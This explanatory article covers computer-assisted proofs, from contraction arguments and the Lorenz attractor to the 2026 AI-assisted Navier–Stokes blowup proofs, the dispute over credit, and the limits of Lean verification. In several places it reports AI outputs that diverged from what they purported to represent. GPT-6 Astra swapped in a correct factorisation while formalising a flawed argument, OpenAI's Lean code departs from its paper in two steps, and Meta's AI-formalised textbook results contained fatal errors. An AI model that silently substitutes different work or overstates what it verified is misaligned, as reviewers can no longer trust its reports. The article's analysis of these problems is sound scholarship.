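The next task is to find out what the step does to other numbers within r of 1.4142. The derivative of T is 1 − x/1.4142, which is 0 at the centre and at most about 0.707r in size at distance r. The step therefore brings any two of these numbers closer together, multiplying the distance between them by at most 0.707r. If x starts within r of the centre, T(x) is within 0.707r² of T(1.4142), which is itself within 1.36 × 10⁻⁵ of the centre. So the step keeps every such x within r of the centre if

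1.36 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.707r² < r.

This holds for r = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, where the left-hand side is about 1.36001 × 10⁻⁵. (A program would round 0.707 up, which makes no difference here.) Repeating the step then gives a sequence that stays within r of 1.4142 and converges to a limit, because each move is much smaller than the last. The step leaves this limit unchanged, so the limit's square is exactly 2. There is no second solution within r, because the step is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two points in this range closer together, and so it can't leave two different points unchanged.

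The inequality also holds for r = 1.41, so there is no other solution between 0.0042 and 2.8242. *A Framework for the Numerical Computation and a Posteriori Verification* (2016) describes the general pattern, in which there is a range of valid radii between two limits. The smallest radius bounds the error of the approximation, and the largest gives a minimum distance to any other solution.

### Solving for a function

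The contraction argument uses only distances, so it also works when the unknown is a function, in any space where functions have a suitable notion of size. Wang, Mischaikow and Gameiro (2026), in *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method*, give a small example, which they checked in Lean. They look for a function x(t) whose square is 1/3 + t. Writing it as a power series a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + … turns one unknown function into infinitely many unknown numbers. The approximate solution keeps only three of them:

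0.5774 + 0.8660t − 0.6495t².

The size of a series is the sum of all the terms |aₙ|/4ⁿ. If the difference between two series has size r, their values differ by at most r for every t between −1/4 and 1/4.

The residual is easy to handle because the square of a quadratic has only five coefficients. After correction, the residual's size is at most 0.018. But the derivative now acts on infinitely many coefficients, so it is an infinite table of numbers, which no computer can invert. Wang and colleagues use an approximate inverse that applies a 3 × 3 table to the first three coefficients and multiplies every later coefficient by 0.866, which is 1/(2 × 0.5774).

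This rule would be exact if the approximate solution were just the constant 0.5774. The other two terms cause an error of at most

0.866 × 2 × (0.8660/4 + 0.6495/16) ≈ 0.445.

A person can do this estimate by hand, and it covers the whole tail at once, because the size of a product of two series is never more than the product of their sizes. Wang and colleagues allow 0.46 for this error and 0.002 for rounding in the table. The condition becomes

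0.018 + 0.462r + 2.8r² < r,

and it holds for r = 0.0996. The term in r is new and reflects the use of an approximate inverse.

For differential equations, the tail is often easier to control because solving them involves integration, which turns tⁿ into tⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) and so shrinks the later coefficients. Wang and colleagues also treat the Lorenz equations, which have three unknown functions, and keep 31 coefficients of each. Integration divides the tail estimate by 31, reducing it from 9.3 to 0.3. They prove that a solution starting from a given point exists, and is close to the one they computed, for times up to 0.15 in either direction.

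### Lanford and the Feigenbaum conjectures

Analysts were using this method long before proof assistants could check it. One of the first major examples concerns formulas such as 1 − μx², applied repeatedly with each output as the next input. For small μ the outputs settle to a single value. As μ increases they settle into a cycle of two values, then four, then eight, and the doublings accumulate near μ = 1.40115. In the 1970s Mitchell Feigenbaum noticed that the gaps between successive doublings shrink by a factor approaching 4.669, and that quite different formulas give the same factor.

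Feigenbaum's explanation uses an operation that applies a function twice and then enlarges the middle of the resulting graph to the original scale. This turns a function with a cycle of eight into one with a cycle of four. He conjectured that the operation leaves a certain function g unchanged, and that near g it stretches differences between functions in just one direction, by a factor of 4.669, and shrinks them in all others. The spacing of the doublings would then depend on g, not on the starting formula.

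In *A Computer-Assisted Proof of the Feigenbaum Conjectures*, Lanford (1982) proved that g exists, starting from a polynomial of degree 20. His very crude approximate inverse divides by 3.669 in the stretching direction and only changes the sign in the others. He showed that the resulting step multiplies distances by less than 0.9 between functions within 0.01 of the polynomial, and moves the polynomial by less than 4 × 10⁻⁶. Repeated steps can move it at most ten times as far, so they stay well inside this region and converge to g, which lies within 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the polynomial.

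As in the square-root example, the derivative is an infinite table. Lanford estimated all but finitely many entries analytically, and a computer bounded the rest using interval arithmetic. The same bounds show that there is only one stretching direction. Lanford left one property as "almost certainly true", namely that a certain curve of functions crosses at an angle, and does not just touch, the boundary where a cycle doubles. Five years later, *A complete proof of the Feigenbaum conjectures* (Eckmann and Wittwer, 1987) gave a further proof.

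The proof needed very little computing. Lanford estimated that someone with a non-programmable calculator could do the calculations for g and its stretching direction in a few days. Tymoczko's complaint that nobody can survey the four-colour calculations would hardly apply to this proof.

### Tucker and the Lorenz attractor

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations as a crude model of the atmosphere:

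ẋ = 10(y − x), ẏ = 28x − y − xz, ż = xy − 8z/3,

where a dot means a rate of change. In simulations, almost every path ends up circling the two wings of a butterfly-shaped set, the Lorenz attractor, and switches between them irregularly. Tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to completely different paths. A simulation cannot prove this, because its rounding errors grow in the same way, and a path that looks irregular might eventually settle into a very long cycle. Mathematicians had studied a geometric model that had the right behaviour by definition, but nobody could show that Lorenz's own equations behaved like it. In 1998 Stephen Smale included the question in a list of problems for the next century.

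Tucker (2002), in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, proved that they do. The program takes a small rectangle in the plane z = 27 and encloses all the paths that start there in boxes until they next come down through the plane, splitting any box that grows too large. It adds any new rectangle that the returning boxes touch to its list. The list started with one rectangle and stopped growing at 7,260, and the symmetry of the equations gives another 7,260. Every path that starts in one of these rectangles therefore returns to one of them, unless it runs into the origin and stays there. The same applies after each return, so the program needs to calculate only one circuit from each rectangle to prove this for all future time.

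The region might still contain only a single stable cycle. To rule this out, the program gave each rectangle a narrow fan of directions and checked that the motion carries each fan into the fans of the rectangles where it lands. It also bounded how much the motion stretches short segments pointing in those directions. The motion cuts a segment in two if the segment crosses the line of points whose paths run into the origin. Tucker proved that segments more than double in length between one cut and the next, so the longer piece keeps growing until it spreads over the whole attractor. The main program ran for about 100 hours on 20 workstations.

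The program could not deal with the origin, where the motion stops. Paths slow down without limit as they approach it, so the program would need more and more steps. Whenever a box entered a cube of width 0.2 around the origin, the program therefore stopped computing steps and used formulas that Tucker had derived by analysis to find where the box comes out. The formulas rely on a change of coordinates that makes the motion almost linear. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) reports that this part of the proof takes up more than half of Tucker's thesis.

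Immler also reports that Tucker found and fixed some bugs in the programs. Tucker accepts on the web page for the proof, *A Rigorous ODE solver and Smale's 14th Problem*, that such a large program is hard to verify, and offers a smaller one as a sanity check. The smaller program follows many individual points from each rectangle by a standard method and compares the results with the rigorous bounds. This could expose a serious mistake but does not prove there is none.

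Immler wrote a new program for differential equations and proved it correct in the proof assistant Isabelle. It confirmed Tucker's numerical results in about 132 hours of processor time, compared with about 30 for Tucker's own program on another recent machine. Immler assumed the formulas near the origin and did not verify the final argument from the numerical bounds to the attractor. The check also relies on software that translates Isabelle's definitions into a program and runs it.

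### A result from 2026 and the limits of the method

Researchers have since applied such methods to many other problems, including singularities in fluids. *Oscillatory motion to collision and infinity* (2026) uses them for orbits in a simplified model of the Earth, the Moon and a third body. *A short open space curve of unit width* (2026) uses them in geometry, to construct a short curve of width 1. The width of a curve in space is the smallest distance between two parallel planes with the whole curve between them. The numbers that determine the curve's shape must satisfy a system of equations. Within a small box around an approximate solution, a Newton step multiplies distances between points by at most 0.001, and it moves the approximate solution by only about 10⁻¹⁵, so the box contains exactly one true solution. Interval arithmetic in Lean then shows that the curve's length is between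 3.90512404 and 3.90512429, so the shortest curve of width 1 has length at most 3.90512429.

The method fails if the derivative has no inverse at the solution. The equation x² = 0 has the solution 0, where the derivative is also 0. Starting from a small number e, the condition becomes

e/2 + r²/e < r,

and no r satisfies it, however small e is. Better software wouldn't help, because changing the equation very slightly to x² = −10⁻¹⁰⁰ leaves it with no real solution at all. Tucker (2013), in *The Lorenz attractor exists*, calls the conditions in his proof "open", which means that they remain true after any small enough change, and describes such conditions as perfect for interval methods.

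High dimensions are another obstacle. Cutting each side of a region into ten pieces gives 100 boxes in two dimensions but 10 billion in ten dimensions. Tucker could work with rectangles because every path keeps returning to a plane. The Newton–Kantorovich method needs only one region around the approximate solution, but it has to invert a table of numbers. With 30 coefficients in each direction, a function of three variables has 27,000 coefficients, and the table has 729 million entries. The program may also fail to verify the condition if the approximate solution is poor, or the wrong solution altogether. This failure does not show that there is no solution.

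Software errors are harder to notice, because a faulty program may report success. A proof assistant reduces this risk but is often slower. In the square-root example, Lean's kernel checked the whole calculation. In the Lorenz example, Wang and colleagues left seven of the checks to faster compiled code, so the proof also relies on Lean's compiler being correct.

The library also lets tail estimates be reused. Once somebody has proved them for one type of equation, another equation of that type needs only new numbers, though a new type still needs new analysis. Wang and colleagues mostly used the AI models Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to help write the library. They found that handing everything to an AI agent worked for getting a proof that Lean accepts, but went badly when they wanted well-organised code that others could reuse.

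Tucker's calculation did add to mathematicians' understanding of the Lorenz equations. In the geometric model, segments in the chosen directions stretch everywhere. To Tucker's surprise, the real equations also have regions where the segments shrink, in places to about an eighth of their length. The proof still works because paths that reach the regions of strongest shrinking have just passed close to the origin, where the segments stretch by far more. But the theorem covers only Lorenz's original constants and values close to them, and it does not establish how far the behaviour extends.

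Lanford's bounds are also local. They show that a suitable function g exists near one particular polynomial but don't rule out others far away. According to the encyclopedia article *Oscar Lanford*, Dennis Sullivan later proved that g is the only such function in a broad class. In 1999, 17 years after Lanford's paper, Mikhail Lyubich published the first proof without a computer that covers both g and its stretching direction.

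## Singularities in fluid equations, by simulation and by analysis

Mathematicians who study fluids tried to find proofs with and without a computer at the same time, unlike those who proved the Feigenbaum conjectures. They wanted to know whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with a smooth flow reaching infinite speed in finite time.

### The equations and the prize problem

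The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid as if it were continuous, with no molecules. For a fluid of constant density (set to 1) they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, ∇ · u = 0.

The velocity at each point and time is u, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, whose velocity changes both because the flow changes over time and because the parcel moves to where the flow is different. On the right, the pressure term pushes fluid towards lower pressure, and the viscosity term evens out differences in velocity between neighbouring parcels. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible. Without the viscosity term, these are the Euler equations.

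A solution blows up if it is smooth until some finite time, when its velocity, or the velocity's rate of change from place to place, grows without limit. A quantity x that grows at the rate x doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. If it starts at 1 and grows at the rate x² instead, it equals 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at t = 1. The term (u · ∇)u contains the velocity twice, so it might cause growth of this kind, while viscosity counteracts such growth. Similarly, if a damping term changes the growth rate of x to x² − x, then x decays to zero if it starts at 1/2 but still blows up if it starts at 2.

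A fluid differs from this example because (u · ∇)u only moves energy around, without creating any. The speed can therefore become infinite only in a region that shrinks to nothing. If a fixed amount of energy is concentrated in a three-dimensional region of width ℓ, the speed grows like 1/ℓ^(3/2) as ℓ shrinks, so the fluid crosses the region in a time proportional to ℓ^(5/2). Viscosity takes a time proportional to ℓ² to smooth the region out, which is longer when ℓ is small. In two dimensions, both times are proportional to ℓ². Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved that two-dimensional solutions stay smooth forever, according to the lecture notes *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026).

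In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the three-dimensional question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official description, by Charles Fefferman, offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements, labelled A to D:

| | Infinite space | Periodic box |
|---|---|---|
| With no force, every smooth starting flow stays smooth for ever | A | B |
| For some smooth starting flow and smooth force, the solution breaks down | C | D |

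In a periodic box, fluid that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. In infinite space, the starting flow and the force must die away at large distances, and the energy must stay bounded. A and C would both be true if a fluid could blow up only with the help of a force, so they are not opposites.

For almost any velocity, one can find a matching force f by putting the velocity into the equations and calling whatever is left over f. A proof of C needs a velocity that becomes infinite while f stays smooth, which means that f and all its derivatives remain finite.

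### Simulated singularities

In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated the Euler equations in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. They reported that the fastest local rotation in the fluid grew about 300-million-fold. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, calls this "the first really serious claim of singularity" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. But a simulation has to stop before the rotation becomes infinitely fast, so the growth might have levelled off later.

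To turn such a simulation into a proof, mathematicians usually look for a self-similar solution, a flow that keeps its shape as it shrinks and speeds up. If they zoom in at the right rate, the flow appears to stand still, so they can study a single profile. Jiajie Chen and Hou computed an approximate profile for the cylinder and bounded its errors with interval arithmetic. In papers from 2022 and 2023, they proved that a flow starting close enough to this profile stays close to it under the same zoom, and therefore blows up.

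Their proof relies on the cylinder's wall, but the Clay problem concerns a fluid without walls. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that without a boundary "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff", whereas a singularity at a wall may come from the fluid's interaction with the wall.

The singularity in the cylinder is stable, so a slightly different starting flow also blows up. Researchers do not expect stable singularities when there is no wall. An unstable one is much harder to simulate, because a disturbance as small as a rounding error pushes the flow away from it. In September 2025 a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind announced several new unstable singularities. They used a neural network to represent a possible profile and trained it to reduce the profile's residual, instead of following a flow forward in time.

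According to details quoted in the discussion thread *DeepMind and Navier Stokes* (Nguyễn, 2025), the networks were small, with thousands to tens of thousands of adjustable numbers. Training could bring the largest residual down to about 10⁻⁸ in three hours on one graphics processor. For some profiles the team got close to the limit of ordinary 16-digit arithmetic. They said this was precise enough for computer-assisted proofs, but had not yet supplied any. The new singularities were for flow through a porous material and for the Euler equations with a wall, so the Clay problem remained open.

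### Blowup in layers

Luis Martínez-Zoroa, a student of Córdoba's, worked by analysis, without a computer, in a 2021 dissertation. By 2023 he and Córdoba had proved that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a rough force. They build the flow from infinitely many smooth layers. As Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon, each new layer is a small, localised ripple, much finer than the flow already there. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates and starts to amplify a finer one. The ripples hardly affect the coarser layers, which makes the process much easier to control.

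Infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time if they shorten quickly enough. For example, if each layer takes half as long as the one before, the total time is finite, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

The difficulty was making the total force smooth, because infinitely many smooth pieces can add up to something rough. For example, the waves sin(2ⁿx)/4ⁿ are all smooth and quickly become tiny, but their second derivatives all have height 1, so the infinite sum has no second derivative. For the total force to be smooth, the force for each layer has to shrink faster than any power of the layer's width. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not achieved this.

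Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who also announced the Jacobian counterexample, took up the problem using several language models. Alpöge worked in a personal capacity, not for Anthropic. According to Scientific American, their progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they proved that solutions of the Euler equations with a smooth force can blow up. By 22 August they had checked the proof in Lean. On 7 September they released three papers, on the Euler equations and two related systems. Buckmaster apologised for the state of the papers and called one "AI slop". The pair said they also had a proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, but they had not verified it.

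### OpenAI's forced solution

The next day OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states that, for every positive viscosity, a smooth force can take a fluid from rest to unbounded speed by time t = 1. The force acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time, and the fluid's energy stays bounded until the blowup. This result is statement C, and statement D follows because the flow fits inside a box.

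The core of the flow is a slender vortex. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and escapes along it, upwards and downwards. Moving inwards makes it spin faster, as skaters do when they pull in their arms, although viscosity carries some of the rotation back out. When the time left is τ = 1 − t, the sizes are roughly

radius τ^(1/2), height τ^(1/2 − h), speed 1/τ^(1/2 + h),

where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Each time τ falls by a factor of 100, the radius becomes ten times smaller and the speed rises by slightly more than a factor of ten. The energy is proportional to the volume times the speed squared, or about τ^(1/2 − 3h), so the energy in the core falls to zero while its speed becomes infinite. Viscosity acts faster as the core narrows, but the flow towards the axis keeps pace with it, since both rates grow like 1/τ.

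This core has to join a calmer flow outside. The two flows do not match in the ring-shaped region between them, and the force needed to make up the difference would become infinite at t = 1. OpenAI's proof therefore adds oscillating pulses that supply this force from within the fluid.

The velocity in a pulse averages to zero around the ring, but the pulse can still carry momentum. In one half of a wave, fluid moves outwards and rotates faster than its surroundings, while in the other half it moves inwards and rotates more slowly. Both halves add to the outward flow of rotation, just as (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) are both 1. Two families of pulses, carrying rotation and vertical momentum in different proportions, cancel the leading infinite part of the mismatch in the ring, and further corrections remove the rest.

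An exponentially small force starts each pulse, which then grows by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid. The same difference gradually shortens the pulse's waves, until viscosity damps them. The pulses become finer and more frequent as t approaches 1. The force that remains after the cancellations is smooth, even at the moment of blowup.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents were working at once in the group that found the proof. They reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started, using about 130 billion output tokens (the pieces of text a model writes). GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean, although the code does not match the paper in every respect. The agents' total working time was less than the roughly 100 years that 10,000 agents would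 accumulate in 88 hours, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems along the way.

People guided the search. They assigned statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. They also set easier problems, and in about 50 hours nearly 100 agents produced a proof of blowup for the Euler equations without any force. OpenAI then shifted its effort to Navier–Stokes, gave the agents the Euler solution, and used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

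The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but OpenAI's announcement does not describe what they computed or read. OpenAI calls the proof analytical, so it does not rest on a simulation, but numerical experiments may have helped the agents choose the shape of the vortex. The stored pages presumably included the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports OpenAI's statement that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, gets the same figure by applying GPT-6 Astra's public rate to the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its problems. At that rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million, which fits the estimate of several million dollars that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine.

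Many specialists were less satisfied with the result because of the force. According to Scientific American, most experts leave f out of the problem because they assumed it made no difference to whether a fluid blows up. The objection does not affect Fefferman's version of the prize question, since C explicitly allows a smooth force, and Fefferman said he was thrilled that the problem was solved. But the force in OpenAI's proof has to start infinitely many pulses at the right places and times, so the proof gives little reason to think that a fluid would blow up without a force. It also left A and B open.

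### The dispute over credit

Both sides agree that OpenAI began work after hearing rumours that somebody had solved a major problem, and that the rumours probably referred to Buckmaster and Alpöge. They disagree about what else OpenAI knew.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to clear up the rumours, and spoke to him and Bubeck three days later. Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI had also used a smooth force, because he knew of almost nobody else working on that approach. He asked whether OpenAI's models had learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, but did not claim to know.

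Buckmaster says that Bubeck offered to let him write up the Navier–Stokes result, but without Alpöge as an author, because Alpöge works for Anthropic. He says that when he said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?"

Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that it offered them a joint announcement recognising their priority. It accepts that they were first to prove blowup for the forced Euler equations. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

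The published evidence doesn't settle the matter. OpenAI's agents could have chosen to use a force without a tip, since options C and D of the Clay problem allow one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches appear to be different, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, even though Bubeck said its Euler proof was totally different.

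Judging by the descriptions of the mathematics, both views seem partly right. OpenAI's pulses, like the earlier layers, grow by drawing on a coarser flow. But each layer takes over from the one before, whereas the pulses support a collapsing vortex.

The origin of the general strategy is clearer. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Understanding AI argues that OpenAI broke the norms of mathematics even if it took nothing from Buckmaster and Alpöge. Mathematicians can share early results because they trust others not to rush to finish the work first.

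### Removing the force

On 20 November 2026 Buckmaster and Alpöge announced proofs of blowup without any force for both the Euler and the Navier–Stokes equations. They wrote the Euler proof with Matei Coiculescu, and it also has a Lean version. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as human-readable. The Navier–Stokes proof is less polished, though Tao considers its general strategy broadly clear. Buckmaster, Alpöge and Coiculescu all relied heavily on AI.

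For the Navier–Stokes equations, Buckmaster and Alpöge returned to the method of computing an approximate solution and proving that a true one lies nearby. Their solution is discretely self-similar, meaning it looks the same each time one zooms in by a certain factor but may change in between. If the proof is correct, it refutes A and B, and it also establishes C and D, since zero is a smooth force. This result is stronger than OpenAI's, but it depends on a large calculation, whereas OpenAI's has an analytical proof.

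Other mathematicians cannot yet check that calculation. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean code has roughly 600,000 lines but assumes that a particular numerical profile exists. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released the profile or a separate check of it by interval arithmetic. They published only a cryptographic hash, which would show whether the file was later changed but does not reveal its contents. Several days after the announcement, the file was still unavailable, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, and nobody outside the team had reported checking that the Lean statement expresses the real problem.

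The Clay Institute published its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) in September, after OpenAI's claim. According to Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), the institute's rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, normally a peer-reviewed journal. The institute considers a prize only after at least two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept the solution, so it could not award one for either proof before late 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the money. The rules also allow the institute to share the prize with other mathematicians if a solution depends crucially on their published ideas, so Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could receive part of it.

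## What formal proof checkers guarantee and how large formalisations are built

Both Navier–Stokes proofs and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture come with Lean code. Such code lets a machine do part of a referee's work, which is valuable if AI systems produce proofs faster than people can read them. But a machine can only check a proof against a formal statement, and people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about.

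### Proofs as programs

Programming languages sort expressions into types. In Lean, the expression 3 has the type Nat, for natural number. Lean also treats a proposition as a type, and the expressions of that type are its proofs. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that every n has some property is a function that takes any n and returns a proof that n has the property. Lean can therefore check a proof by checking that an expression has the right type.

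Here is a complete proof that "A and B" implies "B and A":

```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line gives the theorem a name, lets A and B be any propositions, and states the claim after the colon. The second line is the proof, a function whose input h is a proof of "A and B". The first half of h proves A, the second half proves B, and the angle brackets put them together in the opposite order. If they were in the original order, Lean would report an error, because there would be a proof of A where a proof of B is required.

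Writing out every term like this would be tedious, so people mostly use tactics, which are commands that build terms. The theorem about sums of odd numbers then looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

def oddSum : Nat → Nat
  | 0 => 0
  | n + 1 => oddSum n + (2 * n + 1)

theorem oddSum_eq (n : Nat) : oddSum n = n * n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [oddSum, ih]
    ring
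```

- The import line loads Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.
- The definition sets the sum of the first 0 odd numbers to 0, and gets the sum of the first n + 1 by adding 2n + 1 to the sum of the first n.
- The theorem line states that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n × n, and "by" starts a list of tactics.
- The tactic "induction" splits the goal into a case for 0 and a case for k + 1.
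- In the case for 0, "rfl" succeeds because both sides work out to the same number.
- In the case for k + 1, "ih" is the assumption that the theorem holds for k. The tactic "rw" uses the definition and this assumption to turn the goal into k × k + (2k + 1) = (k + 1) × (k + 1).
- The tactic "ring" proves this equation using the ordinary rules of algebra.

Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Equational Theories Project* that a program called the elaborator then translates the tactics into a term in a very simple language, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks that term. A tactic can contain mistakes, or call software that does, without making a false theorem pass, because the kernel should reject any faulty term the tactic produces.

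### What a reader still has to trust

The kernel itself could have a bug. Bolan and colleagues describe such bugs as rare but "not entirely non-existent". If a bug lets someone prove a contradiction, they can prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which demonstrated a bug in Lean. The bug made Lean 4.33.1 show a few lines as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had taken mathematicians over 350 years to prove. It affected every stable version up to that one, and the first test release of version 4.34 includes a fix. The bug doesn't make older proofs wrong unless they happen to exploit it.

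A reader also has to trust the axioms. Lean has a few standard ones, but users can add more, and the keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a statement without proof. A command lists everything a theorem assumes, so an extra axiom is easy to find, but somebody has to judge whether it is true. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that formalises the new results in a paper and enters the older theorems the paper relies on, with citations, as axioms that people then need to review.

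Definitions can be harder to check. Suppose a text defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, because x = n, y = 0 is always a solution. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean will still accept theorems about n. The usual Lean function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so n becomes 0. Someone can then set r = 1/(n + 1) and prove that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, although r is undefined under the text's definition of n.

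This is a failure of statement fidelity, the requirement that the formal statement match what the mathematicians meant. Bolan and colleagues write that only human review can guard against such mistakes. This review takes far less work than reading the proof. To know what a Lean proof of several million lines establishes, a person needs to read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

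A second checker helps with some of these problems. Lean allows programs to add results to its store of known theorems without sending them through the kernel. lean4checker sends all the results through the kernel again, which catches any that skipped it but doesn't catch a bug in the kernel. lean4lean is a separately written kernel, so an invalid proof would pass both only if each had a bug that let it through. Neither tool can detect a wrong definition or a theorem that is weaker than its name suggests, because both check only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Having another person write the statement from scratch, preferably in a different proof assistant, gives some protection against these errors.

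### OpenAI's paper and its Lean proof

A Lean proof of the right theorem doesn't show that the proof in the accompanying paper is correct, because the two may follow different reasoning. For example, Bastounis and colleagues, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, wrote a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result.

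A study published online on 6 October 2026 compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that two steps do not match. One of them solves for a function on a periodic square whose rate of change in a fixed direction is a given function F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of F, whereas the Lean code needs m + 5.

The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the paper because it uses a different sum. Both arguments break F into waves and divide each wave by a number that can be small, which uses up one derivative. The paper starts with four extra derivatives, so three remain, and the sizes of the waves then fall like the inverse cube of their frequency, which is fast enough for their sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms fall like the inverse fourth power, so it has to start with five. The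 paper's bound is stronger, and its short argument for it looks sound, but the final theorem evidently doesn't need it, because the Lean proof proves the theorem with the weaker bound.

The other mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the constructed problem must be identical. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also involves how fast that difference varies in space, and neither bound easily implies the other. The paper cites a known theorem about recovering the pressure from the velocity, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact that is easy to prove from scratch, perhaps to avoid formalising that theorem.

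Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but that the paper's argument needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code reflects a real solution to the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

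This reply is plausible, and if it is correct, the theorem is unaffected. But mathematicians who study the paper to understand the blowup then cannot rely on Lean to have checked what they are reading. Confidence in the theorem depends on whether the formal statement matches the prize problem. As of 20 September, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had found no announcement that anyone outside OpenAI had independently compiled the code, examined its axioms and compared its statements with options C and D.

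Bastounis and colleagues also claim on theoretical grounds that translating mathematics faithfully is harder than any computational problem. They consider definitions like "the smallest n for which this equation has no solution", where a faithful translator would first have to know whether such an n exists. They prove that no program can always decide this, even with a device that can determine which programs eventually stop. But the result seems to matter little for ordinary papers, because mathematicians normally prove that an object exists before they use it.

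Their practical evidence is more worrying. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results soon afterwards. Meta reported that its AI system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results it had proved in algebraic geometry seemed to be exactly those already in Mathlib. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by using other AI systems.

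### Splitting a proof among strangers

Before AI systems could write much Lean, large formalisations depended on dividing the work among people. Many projects use a blueprint, a document that breaks a proof into small lemmas, each with a statement and a sketch of its proof in ordinary language. Patrick Massot's software for Lean links each lemma to its formal version and draws a graph showing which lemmas depend on which. Colours show which lemmas are finished and which are ready to start. A volunteer can take on one lemma without understanding the whole proof, because the work requires only the statements of the lemmas it depends on. The organisers can accept a proof from a stranger because Lean checks it.

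The Liquid Tensor Experiment made this way of working well known. In December 2020 Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to formalise a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces, which he and Dustin Clausen had introduced so that algebraic methods could be used in analysis. Scholze had written a proof but was not completely sure of it, and suspected that few people had gone through the details. A group led by Johan Commelin formalised the most difficult part by the end of May 2021 and the whole theorem by July 2022. The work confirmed the proof, and Commelin also found a simpler construction that could replace one of the deep results Scholze had used.

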